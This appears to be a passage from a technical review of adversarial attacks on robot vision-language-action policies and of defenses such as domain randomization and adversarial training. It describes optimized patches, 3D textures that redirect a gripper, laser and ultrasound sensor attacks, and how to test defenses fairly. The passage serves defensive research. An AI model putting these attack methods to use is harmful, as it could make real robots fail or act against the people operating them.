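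Jin and colleagues think that per-frame changes make the policy attend to the relevant objects. A simpler explanation is that the policy trains on more backgrounds. With 100 demonstrations, per-episode sampling gives it only 100 backgrounds per task, while per-frame sampling gives it thousands. More backgrounds should help the policy in new rooms but should hardly help against optimized patches.

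### Sensor attacks with only a few settings

Randomization should do best when an attacker has few choices, and many attacks on sensors are of this kind. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *Phantom Menace*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, studied six attacks on cameras and two on microphones:

- A strong laser blinds the camera.
- A projector adds a false image.
- A flickering laser paints colored stripes across the picture, because the camera reads it row by row.
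- Electromagnetic interference discolors strips of the picture.
- Stronger corruption of the same signal joins parts of different frames together.
- Ultrasound disturbs the motion sensor used for image stabilization, which blurs the picture.
- Inaudible sound drowns out a spoken instruction.
- Ultrasound or a laser adds a false command to the instruction.

They simulated these effects, partly from recordings of real attacks, and tested four VLAs on LIBERO. Each of the six camera attacks had one main strength setting with three levels (weak, medium and strong). That makes 18 combinations, which training with randomized attacks can easily cover. OpenVLA did badly under most of them. At the strong level, its average success was below 6% for four of the six attacks. The other three models, which use several cameras, held up much better.

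Lu and colleagues replaced 30% of the training data with attacked images, randomly choosing one of the six camera attacks and a strength between weak and strong. They call this adversarial training, but it is data augmentation with simulated attacks, because they didn't optimize anything against the model. The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites at medium strength.

| Camera attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA, defended | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, defended |
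|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 73.7% | 97.1% | 96.4% |
| Laser blinding | 52.5% | 70.4% | 94.9% | 97.0% |
| Projected image | 42.5% | 45.2% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Laser stripes | 24.4% | 68.2% | 90.3% | 95.8% |
| Electromagnetic strips | 42.6% | 61.6% | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| Joined frames | 4.2% | 15.6% | 74.6% | 93.2% |
| Ultrasound blur | 0.1% | 44.4% | 68.4% | 96.5% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the augmentation removed nearly all of the harm and lowered performance on clean images by less than one point. It also helped OpenVLA a lot against blur and laser stripes, but OpenVLA remained vulnerable when the attack joined frames together. That attack removes part of the scene from OpenVLA's only image, and training cannot recover the missing information. OpenVLA-OFT can still use its other camera and its joint sensors.

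This is good evidence that random sampling can protect against a short list of known attacks. But Lu and colleagues tested the defense only on the six attacks used in training, and only at medium strength, although training included strong attacks. They also tested it only in simulation, and their simulation seems too mild. Undefended π0-fast, a variant of π0, averaged 84% success under the strongest simulated electromagnetic strips. On a real arm with a block-moving task, it succeeded in all ten trials without that attack and in none of the ten with it.

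A real attacker can also vary more than signal strength. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch these signals on and off at will, and so control their timing. A projector can show any picture, so an attacker could optimize the projected image just like a patch. The defense also did not protect the microphones, where a false command cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 7% in one suite and zero in the other three.

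*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) compares an optimized attack with a random control. The attacker shines a spotlight on the workspace and can set its hue, saturation, brightness value, intensity, height and beam angle. The attacker can't look inside the policy, so the search tries settings in simulation and uses the results to pick the next ones. Averaged over three LIBERO suites, the success rate of SmolVLA, a small VLA, fell from 76.3% to 15.2% under random spotlights and to zero under optimized ones, so most of the damage needed no optimization.

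Training with random changes to color, contrast and sharpness almost eliminated the spotlights' effect. Success was 73.1% in normal light, 72.7% under random spotlights and 73.1% under optimized ones. One would hope for this result against a spotlight with six settings, but it counts as protection against an adaptive attack only if the search for those settings was rerun on the augmented policy. In two suites the optimized spotlight did slightly less harm than random ones, so either a new search found nothing useful or the settings came from the search against the original policy.

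### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The spotlight defense had the serious side effect of teaching the policy to ignore color. It shifted hues by up to 180°, so a red ball could appear in any color. The policy still completed up to 90.5% of its attempts on gray images. But when Watanabe and colleagues asked a real robot to pick a red or a blue ball by name, policies trained this way succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing between the balls. SmolVLA without augmentation reached 78.8%. The LIBERO scores did not reveal this problem because a policy can complete those tasks without much use of color.

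To fix this, they left hue alone and varied only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. SmolVLA then picked the right ball in 95.0% of trials in normal light and 88.8% under the spotlight. They call this method adversarial training too, but they drew the color changes uniformly at random because searching for the worst one at every step took too much computation.

Physical parameters, like images, can be randomized too widely. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compares three sets of physical ranges for a walking humanoid. The error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that a policy trained across very different dynamics may favor actions that are safe for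 all of them, and so be cautious even on the normal robot. It recommends measuring the real system first and randomizing only within the remaining uncertainty.

Ranges that are too narrow are harder to notice, because the policy works until conditions fall outside them. Cui and colleagues increased each hardware change in five steps. The average success of eight VLAs fell from 93.2% on the normal setup to 91.4% at the first step, 76.7% at the third and 50.9% at the fifth. They moved the scene camera around the workspace by 5° at the first step and 50° at the fifth. For a camera one meter away, a 5 cm shift is only about 3°, so commonly used camera ranges may not reach even the first step. Plotting success against the size of each change, continuing beyond the training range, shows where a policy starts to fail.

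A policy may also score well only on the kinds of change it trained on. Testing with new draws from the training ranges can't reveal this. Xue and colleagues used a stricter test by keeping some textures out of training, but these were still ordinary surface textures. Cui and colleagues tested OFT-Plus on kinds of change left out of its training, and its advantage over OpenVLA-OFT mostly disappeared. A designer can do the same by leaving one kind of variation, such as blur or covered areas, out of training, then testing the policy on it alongside a policy trained without randomization. If the two do equally badly, the designer has no reason to expect the randomization to protect against attacks of that form.

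## Testing a randomized policy with an attack made for it

Testing a policy on a kind of variation left out of its training measures how well it generalizes, but the changes in such a test are still random. An attacker searches for a change that makes that specific policy fail. A realistic test therefore needs such a search, and the pattern it finds has to keep making the policy fail as the robot moves and the light changes.

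### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT because patterns optimized for a single image often stopped working when the camera moved. For an image classifier, the attacker's problem is:

maximize over x′: E[ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn from T

Here x is the original image or surface texture, x′ is the altered one, and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. The transformation t is drawn from a distribution T and can be a rotation, a change in brightness or a full rendering of the object from a new angle. P is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label, d measures the visible difference between the two versions, and λ sets how much that difference counts. At each step, the attacker draws new transformations, computes how the pattern should change to work better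 under each, and applies the average of those changes.

The method also worked on real objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture meant to make a classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, some other wrong object 16 times and a turtle twice. It also labeled a 3D-printed baseball an espresso, as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. While searching for the textures, the team had varied the object's orientation, the brightness (by factors from 0.5 to 2), the camera noise and the printer's color errors.

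Someone attacking a robot may not care whether the pattern is conspicuous, and can then drop the term with λ. In the notation used earlier for domain randomization, the search becomes:

maximize over δ in S: E[ L(θ, ξ, δ) ], with ξ drawn from q

The maximum is now outside the average because one printed pattern δ has to work in every scene ξ. Domain randomization adjusts the policy θ to lower the average loss over random scenes, while EOT holds θ fixed and adjusts δ to raise it. The attacker can set q equal to the defender's training distribution p, for instance by using the same simulator. The search then tends to find patterns that still work under the lighting, camera shifts and noise on which the policy trained. Patch attacks on VLAs already work this way. The one in *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) gives its patch a new random position, skew and rotation at every time step.

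A defender therefore can't assume that ordinary variation will stop the pattern from working. Randomized training may still make the policy harder to mislead with any pattern in S, but the defender has to test the policy to find out.

Variation in the real scene makes an attack harder. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to work across a wider range of transformations, and that a wide enough range defeats it. For example, no pattern survives if every pixel is set to a random value. But randomizing the lighting in training doesn't change the lighting where the robot works. If a robot trained under a thousand lamps works in a warehouse with one, the attacker's pattern only has to work under that lamp.

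### An object that attracts the gripper

In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), Lee, Yoon and colleagues applied EOT to a robot with a camera on its wrist. Flat patches work poorly there because the robot's movement keeps changing the camera's distance and angle, so the researchers optimized the texture of a whole object, a mustard bottle. (Tex3D, an attack on VLAs, also optimizes the surfaces of objects.) The policy had learned in simulation, by reinforcement learning, to move a gripper to a can of tomato soup. The attack was meant to make the gripper go to the bottle instead.

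To compute such a texture, the attacker has to trace the policy's action back to the colors on the bottle, which the simulator's standard renderer doesn't allow. The team therefore drew the bottle with a differentiable renderer, which can compute how each pixel depends on the texture, and combined it with the simulator's image of the rest of the scene. For the final tests, they used only the standard renderer.

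The order of the views also mattered. A camera captures coarse shapes and colors from far away but fine detail only up close. Optimizing the attack for distant views first and then for closer ones redirected the gripper to the bottle in 80.4% of simulated attempts, compared with 73.7% when all distances were mixed from the start and 67.0% when near views came first.

The next table compares an adversarial object with a flat patch at different viewing angles. Both were optimized in the same way. At 0° the camera faces the patch directly, and near 90° only the patch's edge is visible. "Redirected" means that the gripper went to the adversarial object, and "failed" means that it didn't reach its proper target. All attempts began from positions where the policy could normally succeed.

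| Viewing angle | Patch, redirected | Object, redirected | Patch, failed | Object, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |
| Average of all angles | 39.9% | 57.9% | 60.6% | 69.2% |

A test with flat patches alone would thus understate the danger to a robot with a wrist camera, especially from the side.

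Changes in the scene did little to stop the attack in simulation. The policy failed in 81.1% of attempts under the original conditions, 84.7% in brighter light, 72.2% in dimmer light, 80.4% with added sensor noise and 85.6% with varied backgrounds. A designer would include the same kinds of change in domain randomization.

The team then printed textures for a cube and a cylinder and tested them on a real robot, 30 times in each of four settings.

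| Target and adversarial object | Redirected, simulation | Redirected, real robot | Failed, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can, cube | 71.6% | 60.0% | 73.3% |
| Soup can, cylinder | 76.2% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Cube-shaped target, cube | 72.8% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Cube-shaped target, cylinder | 75.4% | 53.3% | 63.3% |

Under steady dim or bright light, the attack redirected the policy in 47% to 57% of trials. Under changing light from a monitor, it succeeded in 37% of trials with the soup can as the target and 33% with the other target. The drop is consistent with the rule that real variation makes attacks harder, but it could partly be chance, because 30 trials give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points for rates near 50%.

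None of this shows how a policy trained with randomization would have performed, because Lee, Yoon and colleagues report no randomization in training the policy they attacked. They report using domain randomization only in the attack, where they varied the lighting while optimizing the textures so that the textures would carry over from simulation to the real robot.

The study also has no random control, such as a bottle with an unoptimized pattern. Another of its experiments is a rough substitute. It optimized the texture only to disturb the policy's actions, not to draw the gripper anywhere, and the policy failed in 15.2% of attempts and almost never went to the bottle. The presence of a strange bottle therefore probably explains only a small part of the 81.8% failure rate under the full attack. The real-robot tests have no such comparison for failures, but an unfamiliar object alone is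 unlikely to explain why the gripper went straight to it in half or more of the trials.

### A fair comparison

To find out what randomized training adds, a tester has to attack policies that differ only in their training. The comparison could go as follows:

1. Fix what the attacker may change and know, such as one printed square of a given size on the table and full access to the policy. Use the same limit for every policy.
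2. Train four policies from the same starting model, with the same tasks and the same training budget. Train one plainly, one with domain randomization, one with domain randomization and random patches, and one with domain randomization and patches optimized against it during training.
3. Stop changing the policies, then run a fresh EOT search against each one. Start each search from several random patterns and keep the most harmful result.
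4. Run every policy in closed loop with no patch, with a random control, with the patch made for it, and with the patches made for the other three.
5. Count how often each policy fails its task, using the same starting scenes for all of them and none of the scenes used in the search.

The policy trained with random patches is the most informative comparison for the adversarially trained policy. If both see patches of the same size, in the same places and equally often, they differ only in whether the patterns were optimized. Without this comparison, a tester could credit adversarial training with a benefit that comes simply from practice with a partly covered view. *Keep on Going* (2025) similarly gives random and adversarial perturbations the same form and maximum size for humanoid robots.

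An equal training budget can mean an equal number of learning steps or equal computing time. Adversarial training runs a search alongside the ordinary learning, so it needs more time for the same number of steps and completes fewer steps in the same time. Reporting both comparisons would show whether a difference comes from the patches or from the extra computation. The plain policy also needs its full training budget. Kim and colleagues gave the same budget to policies trained on recorded images, edited images and a mixture of the two, so extra training can't explain the differences between them.

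The search should have a minimum budget rather than a fixed one, and the tester should continue until more steps no longer increase the failures. A policy that takes ten times as long to attack as another but then fails just as often isn't more robust, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

An invented example shows why a random patch is needed as a control. Suppose a plain policy and a randomized one both succeed in 90% of attempts with no patch. With a random patch, the plain policy succeeds in 80% and the randomized one in 88%. With patches optimized against each, they succeed in 20% and 30%. Optimizing the patch lowers the plain policy's success rate by 60 points and the randomized one's by 58, so nearly all of the randomized policy's ten-point advantage under attack may come from coping better with any patch. That advantage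 is still useful, but it gives no reason to expect much help against a stronger attack.

Task failure is the right measure because small errors can add up in closed loop, as the OpenVLA results showed. Changes in single actions can help explain a failure but can't replace a count of failed tasks. For a policy that will control real hardware, the tester should also print the worst patches and repeat the main comparison on that hardware, because simulation can overstate or understate the harm. The KAIST textures did less harm on the real robot than in simulation, while electromagnetic interference did more.

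Few studies follow all of these steps, but one comparison on embodied question answering follows most of them. In this task, an agent moves through a building to answer questions about it.

### Reused patches

A policy can also look robust because the attack on it was weak. In robot studies, this probably happens most often because the patch was made for a different policy. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference it makes to create new patches for the policy being tested. They used EDPA, a patch attack from *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) that disturbs how a vision-language-action model encodes the image. They adversarially trained OpenVLA-OFT's visual encoder against EDPA, then put one patch in each of two camera views. The reused patches came from a search against the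 original policy, and the new ones came from repeating that search against the adversarially trained policy with the same number of steps.

| LIBERO suite | Original policy, own patches | Adversarially trained, reused patches | Adversarially trained, fresh patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | 10.0% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On the Goal suite, most of the protection remained when the policies were tested with fresh patches. On the Long suite, the measured gain was 75 points with reused patches but 34 with fresh ones. Even the gains measured with fresh patches may be overestimates, because EDPA can't work out in real time how one patch appears from several cameras, which may weaken the attack. The adversarially trained policies also received 50,000 extra training steps, and the comparison included neither a randomized policy nor a random control. It therefore shows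 how much reused patches can overstate protection, but not how randomization would compare with adversarial training.

Searching for a new attack can still give misleading results if the search covers only one kind of attack. On the Goal suite, the same kind of adversarial training left OpenVLA with 60.4% task success under EDPA patches but 2.8% under an attack that targets the model's attention. A claim that a policy withstands "any patch of this size" needs evidence from several different kinds of search.

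The same applies to training on a stored collection of patches. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which is mainly about attacks on language models, reports that vision research has found that protection learned from precomputed perturbations soon fails under adaptive attacks. Only training that optimizes new perturbations as the model learns has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in that training.

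### Blocked gradients

Most white-box searches follow gradients, so anything that makes the gradients useless can make the search fail without removing the policy's weakness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways this happens. A defense may contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. It may add randomness, so that a gradient computed from one random draw steers the search wrong. Or it may pass the image through so many stages that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit.

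"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses for image classifiers from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on blocked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. When a defense has a step without a useful gradient, the attack runs the real defense forward but computes the gradient with a smooth approximation. When a defense is random, the attack averages over many draws, as in EOT.

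One of the broken defenses closely resembles data augmentation. It randomly resized each image and added a random border before classification. Its designers' strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed a search over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Such a search, using EOT, reduced the accuracy to zero. Randomly changing a robot's camera images while it works may therefore stop weaker attacks without protecting the robot from one designed for those changes.

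Something similar could happen with policies that produce actions by repeatedly refining random noise, because they combine randomness with a long chain of steps. In *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) attacked single refinement steps to avoid the heavy computation of a gradient through the whole chain. They tested small changes to the entire camera image on ten versions of six robot tasks. Random noise lowered the average score or success rate by at most ten points, while a targeted attack, recomputed as the robot moved, reduced the average to 10% or less in every case. Changing the whole image requires access to the camera system, so the result doesn't apply directly to printed patches. But it casts doubt on the idea, raised by Pang and colleagues for π0.5, that repeated refinement protects a policy by smoothing out disturbances.

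Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list five signs of blocked gradients:

- A one-step attack does more harm than one with many steps.
- An attack without gradients does more harm than one that uses them.
- An attack with no size limit still sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds failures that the search misses.
- Raising the size limit doesn't increase the harm.

Most of these take little effort to check with patches. If a random patch or one made for another policy does more harm than the patch made for the policy being tested, the search for the new patch has failed. The augmented policy in the spotlight study by Watanabe and colleagues showed a mild form of this in two suites. A tester can also let the patch grow until it fills the camera's view. A robot with a second camera or joint sensors may still succeed sometimes, but it shouldn't do better than it does with the covered camera switched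 off.

Passing these checks doesn't rule out obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the five signs miss some cases, although many researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test.

### Searches with the wrong goal

An attack can also be weak because it optimizes the wrong objective, even when its gradients are good. In the KAIST study, a texture optimized only to disturb the policy's actions seldom caused failures, because the policy recovered once the bottle left the camera's view. A texture optimized to draw the gripper toward the bottle was more effective because it kept the bottle in view. Both attacks targeted the same policy, and a tester who had tried only the weaker one might have called the policy robust.

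Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen published defenses for image classifiers and substantially lowered the claimed accuracy of every one, even though almost all had come with an adaptive test. In many of the original tests, researchers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without working out how the new one might fail. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the original ones, with a goal that matched actual failure and no unnecessary parts. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no standard program can replace adaptive testing, because the attack has to fit the defense.

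*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes a detector that checks whether the robot in the image matches the readings from its joint sensors. In one test, the attacker searched for a patch with an added penalty for changing how the robot appears to the model. With a strong penalty, the patch did about as much harm as random noise. Random noise is a sensible control, and the result could mean that effective patches have to disturb what the detector checks. But Tramèr and colleagues advise avoiding extra penalties where possible because they make the search harder, so a different formulation might still find a patch that does harm while leaving the robot's appearance to the model largely unchanged.

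Training a policy against weak attacks also distorts comparisons, because the policy ends up less robust than adversarial training could make it. One defense in the 2018 group, which combined adversarial training with a special encoding of pixel values, had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. A better attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% of ordinary adversarial training, because the classifier had been trained against a weak attack. If an adversarially trained policy with the same flaw were compared with randomization, randomization would look better than it is.

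### How many trials a comparison needs

Even with the right attacks, a small difference between two policies can be chance. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of trials per policy, n, is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

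Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power. For success rates of 50% and 60%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 trials per policy. A slightly different version in *Statistical primer*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 388. Telling 50% from 70% takes about 91 trials per policy, and telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

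Many robot studies use far fewer trials. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, notes that when the success rate is near 50%, ten trials on a task give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and another in 11 of 17, which still left an 11% chance that the second was better.

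Testing the effect of randomization can take even more trials. To show that optimizing the patch lowers a randomized policy's success rate by ten percentage points less than a plain policy's, a tester has to estimate four success rates: each policy's with a random patch and with a patch optimized against it. If all four are near 50%, each takes about 785 trials to estimate. That is manageable in simulation, where Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran 500 attempts per condition, but hard to do on a real robot.

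Testing both policies on the same starting scenes reduces the number of trials needed. For a 20-point difference, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs instead of 93 separate trials per policy, though the reduction depends on how often the two policies' outcomes differ on the same scene. Sequential tests, which analyze results as they arrive and can stop early, also require fewer trials. The stopping rule has to be fixed in advance, because rechecking an ordinary test until it shows a difference produces false findings.

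All these figures assume independent trials. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that more trials in the same session add little information when the results are closely related. Trials with the same patch have this problem too. A thousand of them measure that patch precisely, but give little indication of what the next search would find. Testing a single training run is similarly limited, because two runs of the same method can produce policies with different weaknesses. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spread the trials over several training runs and several searches, and report the worst patch found for each policy as well as the average.

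By a common rule of thumb, a policy that completes 300 independent trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as about 1%. In tests against an attacker, this bound applies only to the patches tested.

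## Results on robot arms

Researchers have attacked robot-arm policies with patches and textures optimized against those policies, and usually also tested random patterns of the same size. Nearly all of the policies were released models that had not been trained with domain randomization, so the results give only indirect evidence about randomized training. They do show how much more harm an optimized pattern does than a random one, and what changes when a policy trains on optimized patches.

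### Patterns made for the policy

Xu, Koh and colleagues designed EDPA, the patch attack in the earlier comparison of reused and fresh patches, so that an attacker needs only the policy's encoders. As they explain in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, the visual encoder divides an image into small regions and turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that the language model can process. A second encoder does the same for each word of the instruction. EDPA searches for a patch that scrambles the embeddings of the image regions:

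maximize over δ: E[ 0.8 C + 0.2 A ], averaged over recorded images and their instructions

C = −average over i of log( exp(cos(pᵢ, pᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, pⱼ′)/τ) )

A = average over i and k of |cos(pᵢ, wₖ) − cos(pᵢ′, wₖ)|

Here pᵢ is the embedding of region i in the clean image, pᵢ′ is the embedding of the same region in the image with patch δ, and wₖ is the embedding of word k. The cosine measures how similar two embeddings are, and τ is a constant. C is large when a clean region matches other regions of the patched image as closely as it matches the same region there. A is large when the patch changes how closely the regions match the words.

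The patch covers 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 5% of the view. It has 7,500 color values, as in the linear example earlier. The search takes 50,000 steps and uses only recorded images, without running the robot or using its actions.

In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead optimized the colors of the object the robot had to handle, with a rendering method like the one Lee and colleagues used for the textured mustard bottle. They chose a color for each corner point of the object's surface mesh to push the policy's actions as far as possible from its normal ones. They gave extra weight to moments when the camera image was changing fastest, such as the grasp, when an error is more likely to ruin the task. With this weighting, OpenVLA failed in 88.1% of attempts, compared with 82.1% when every moment counted equally and 73.7% when the weights were random.

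Both teams tested their attacks in closed loop on LIBERO and included a random control. The control was a noise patch of the same size for the patch attacks and noise on the surface of the same object for the texture attacks. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites.

| Policy and attack | Normal scene | Random noise | Optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, patch | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
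| OpenVLA-OFT, patch | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0, patch | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| OpenVLA, texture | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, texture | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0, texture | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
| π0.5, texture | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

Noise accounts for 15% to 29% of the increase in failures in the patch tests and at most 11% in the texture tests. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, it accounted for more than half of the loss for OpenVLA and UniVLA. The share was likely higher because the patches in those tests came from other models, so optimization added less.

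Chen and colleagues also gave the objects plain green, red, yellow or blue surfaces, much like the flat colors of early domain randomization. Average failure rates stayed between 27% and 30% for OpenVLA and between 7% and 9% for OpenVLA-OFT.

These controls compare random and optimized patterns on a fixed policy, so they don't measure the effect of randomized training.

The controls show that a policy can tolerate random surfaces and still be easy to attack. π0.5 completed 92.6% of its attempts with noise on the object, but only 30.7% with the optimized texture. Adding random textures to its training could raise its success rate under noise by at most about five percentage points. The effect on its success rate under attack is unknown.

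Failures rose substantially in all four suites even when Chen and colleagues let each color value change by at most 16 levels out of 255. A harmful texture therefore doesn't have to look extreme, and it can lie well within the range of colors that a simulator samples.

Xu and colleagues found that OpenVLA's attention stayed largely on the arm and the relevant objects when the image contained a noise patch, but moved to the patch when it was an optimized one. The optimized patches contained shapes resembling a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suggest that the encoder has overfitted to the arm's appearance, because robot datasets are small and an arm appears in almost every image from a fixed camera.

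π0 trained on wrist-camera images from the start and resisted EDPA better than OpenVLA-OFT, which added them later. This fits the explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways. If it is right, varying the arm's appearance and the camera view in training might help more than new textures for walls and tables.

Altering the camera images while the robot runs gave almost no protection. Chen and colleagues tried JPEG compression, added noise, blur and fewer color levels, and the failure rate under attack stayed between 86.6% and 87.3%. They didn't retrain the policy on the altered images, so the result doesn't rule out that the same changes would help as data augmentation. It suggests that the adversarial textures don't rely on fine detail that blur or compression would remove.

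### Training on optimized patches

To defend OpenVLA, Xu and colleagues adversarially trained its visual encoder and left the rest of the model alone. At each of 50,000 steps, they improved the patch slightly and then adjusted the encoder to reduce this loss:

minimize over F: E[ ½‖F(v) − F₀(v)‖² + ½‖F(v′) − F₀(v)‖² ]

F₀ is the original encoder, F is the new one, v is a clean image and v′ is the same image with the patch. The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images as they were. The second trains the encoder to produce the same embeddings when the patch is present. Training reset the patch to random noise every 1,000 steps, which exposed the encoder to many different patches, including some still close to random.

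The next table gives OpenVLA's failure rates before and after this training. UPA and UADA are earlier patch attacks that use the whole model and push its actions away from the correct ones. Each figure is an average of three runs of 500 attempts.

| Suite | Encoder | No patch | Random patch | EDPA | UPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Original | 14.1% | 34.8% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
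| Spatial | Adversarially trained | 17.9% | 19.4% | 39.4% | 46.6% | 65.4% |
| Object | Original | 12.0% | 39.2% | 100.0% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| Object | Adversarially trained | 17.3% | 16.0% | 58.6% | 43.9% | 58.8% |
| Goal | Original | 26.9% | 37.9% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Goal | Adversarially trained | 22.8% | 23.0% | 73.9% | 68.3% | 91.6% |
| Long | Original | 48.1% | 74.9% | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
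| Long | Adversarially trained | 49.0% | 50.2% | 91.2% | 86.7% | 97.4% |

The training made random patches almost harmless in every suite, but its protection against EDPA varied much more. Failures under EDPA fell by 61 percentage points on Spatial and 41 on Object, but by only 26 on Goal and 9 on Long. Long had less room for improvement because OpenVLA fails about half of those tasks without any patch. Even counting only the failures that the patch added, the training removed about three-quarters of them on Spatial and only about a sixth on Long.

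EDPA was also no longer the most harmful attack. UADA did at least as much damage in every suite, and the policy still failed more than 90% of the time on Goal and Long. On Spatial, the failure rate was 39.4% under EDPA but 26 percentage points higher under a known patch of the same size, so the EDPA figure alone understates the policy's vulnerability.

Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they made new EDPA patches for the adversarially trained encoder. In a later study, Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested the same defense on OpenVLA with patches made for the original policy. Both teams report that, without a patch, the defended policy succeeded in 77.2% of attempts on Goal and 51.0% on Long. Under EDPA, Zhang, Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 60.4% and 27.6%, while Xu and colleagues measured 26.1% and 8.8%. Xu and colleagues' rates may be lower because they made new patches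 for the defended encoder, but another difference, such as the position of the patch, could also explain the gap.

A more serious gap for the question of randomization is that Xu and colleagues didn't train a policy on random patches. On Spatial, a noise patch raised the original policy's failure rate by about 21 points, and adversarial training removed nearly all of that increase. Training on noise patches might well have done the same. The optimized patch added another 65 points, and these results don't show how much of that further increase training on noise would have removed. Xu and colleagues could have tested this by running the same training with the patch left as random noise.

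The choice of attack in training matters too. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a patch that draws the policy's attention to itself and a defense that corrects where the attention goes. Under this attention attack, the EDPA-trained OpenVLA succeeded in 2.8% of attempts on Goal. With the new defense, OpenVLA succeeded in 73.0% of attempts under the attention attack and 74.6% under EDPA, compared with 79.0% without a patch.

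On Long, the figures were 43.2%, 46.0% and 53.4%. This protection is much broader, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues made these patches for the undefended policy, so patches made for the defended one could do more harm. The defense also has no proof of robustness, unlike CertVLA, a certified defense for VLAs.

### Patterns made for a different policy

The success of a transferred attack depends heavily on which model the pattern was made on. π0.5 looked very robust under the transferred patches of Pang and colleagues, completing 93.6% of its attempts. In tests by Chen and colleagues, however, it failed in 32% of attempts with textures made on OpenVLA, 55% with textures made on π0, its predecessor, and 69% with textures made on π0.5 itself. The source model also mattered when EDPA patches were tested on π0. The failure rate was 24% with patches made on its base model, not much above the 19% with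 noise, and 46% with patches made for the tested version.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a patch that transfers much better. They optimized it on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a policy that predicts how a scene will change as well as choosing actions. They searched for the patch that most changed the policy's internal signals just before it produced its actions. The patch was a 25 cm square lying on the table under the first object that the robot had to move. Both cameras saw the same patch from the correct angles, partly hidden by the objects in front of it. EDPA doesn't do this.

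They used only tasks from the Long suite for the search, then tested the unchanged patch on all four suites and on four other policies. For comparison, they adapted several existing attacks to FastWAM, including TAPDreamer, keeping the patch size and placement the same. The table gives average failure rates, each based on 400 attempts. The last column shows one of the two versions of the new patch; both versions gave similar results.

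| Tested policy | No patch | Random patch | TAPDreamer patch | New patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (source) | 4.5% | 37.8% | 58.5% | 67.5% |
| LaWAM | 1.0% | 7.8% | 11.5% | 63.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 1.5% | 14.0% | 18.0% | 61.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 3.8% | 12.5% | 15.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 7.0% | 23.8% | 25.5% | 74.0% |

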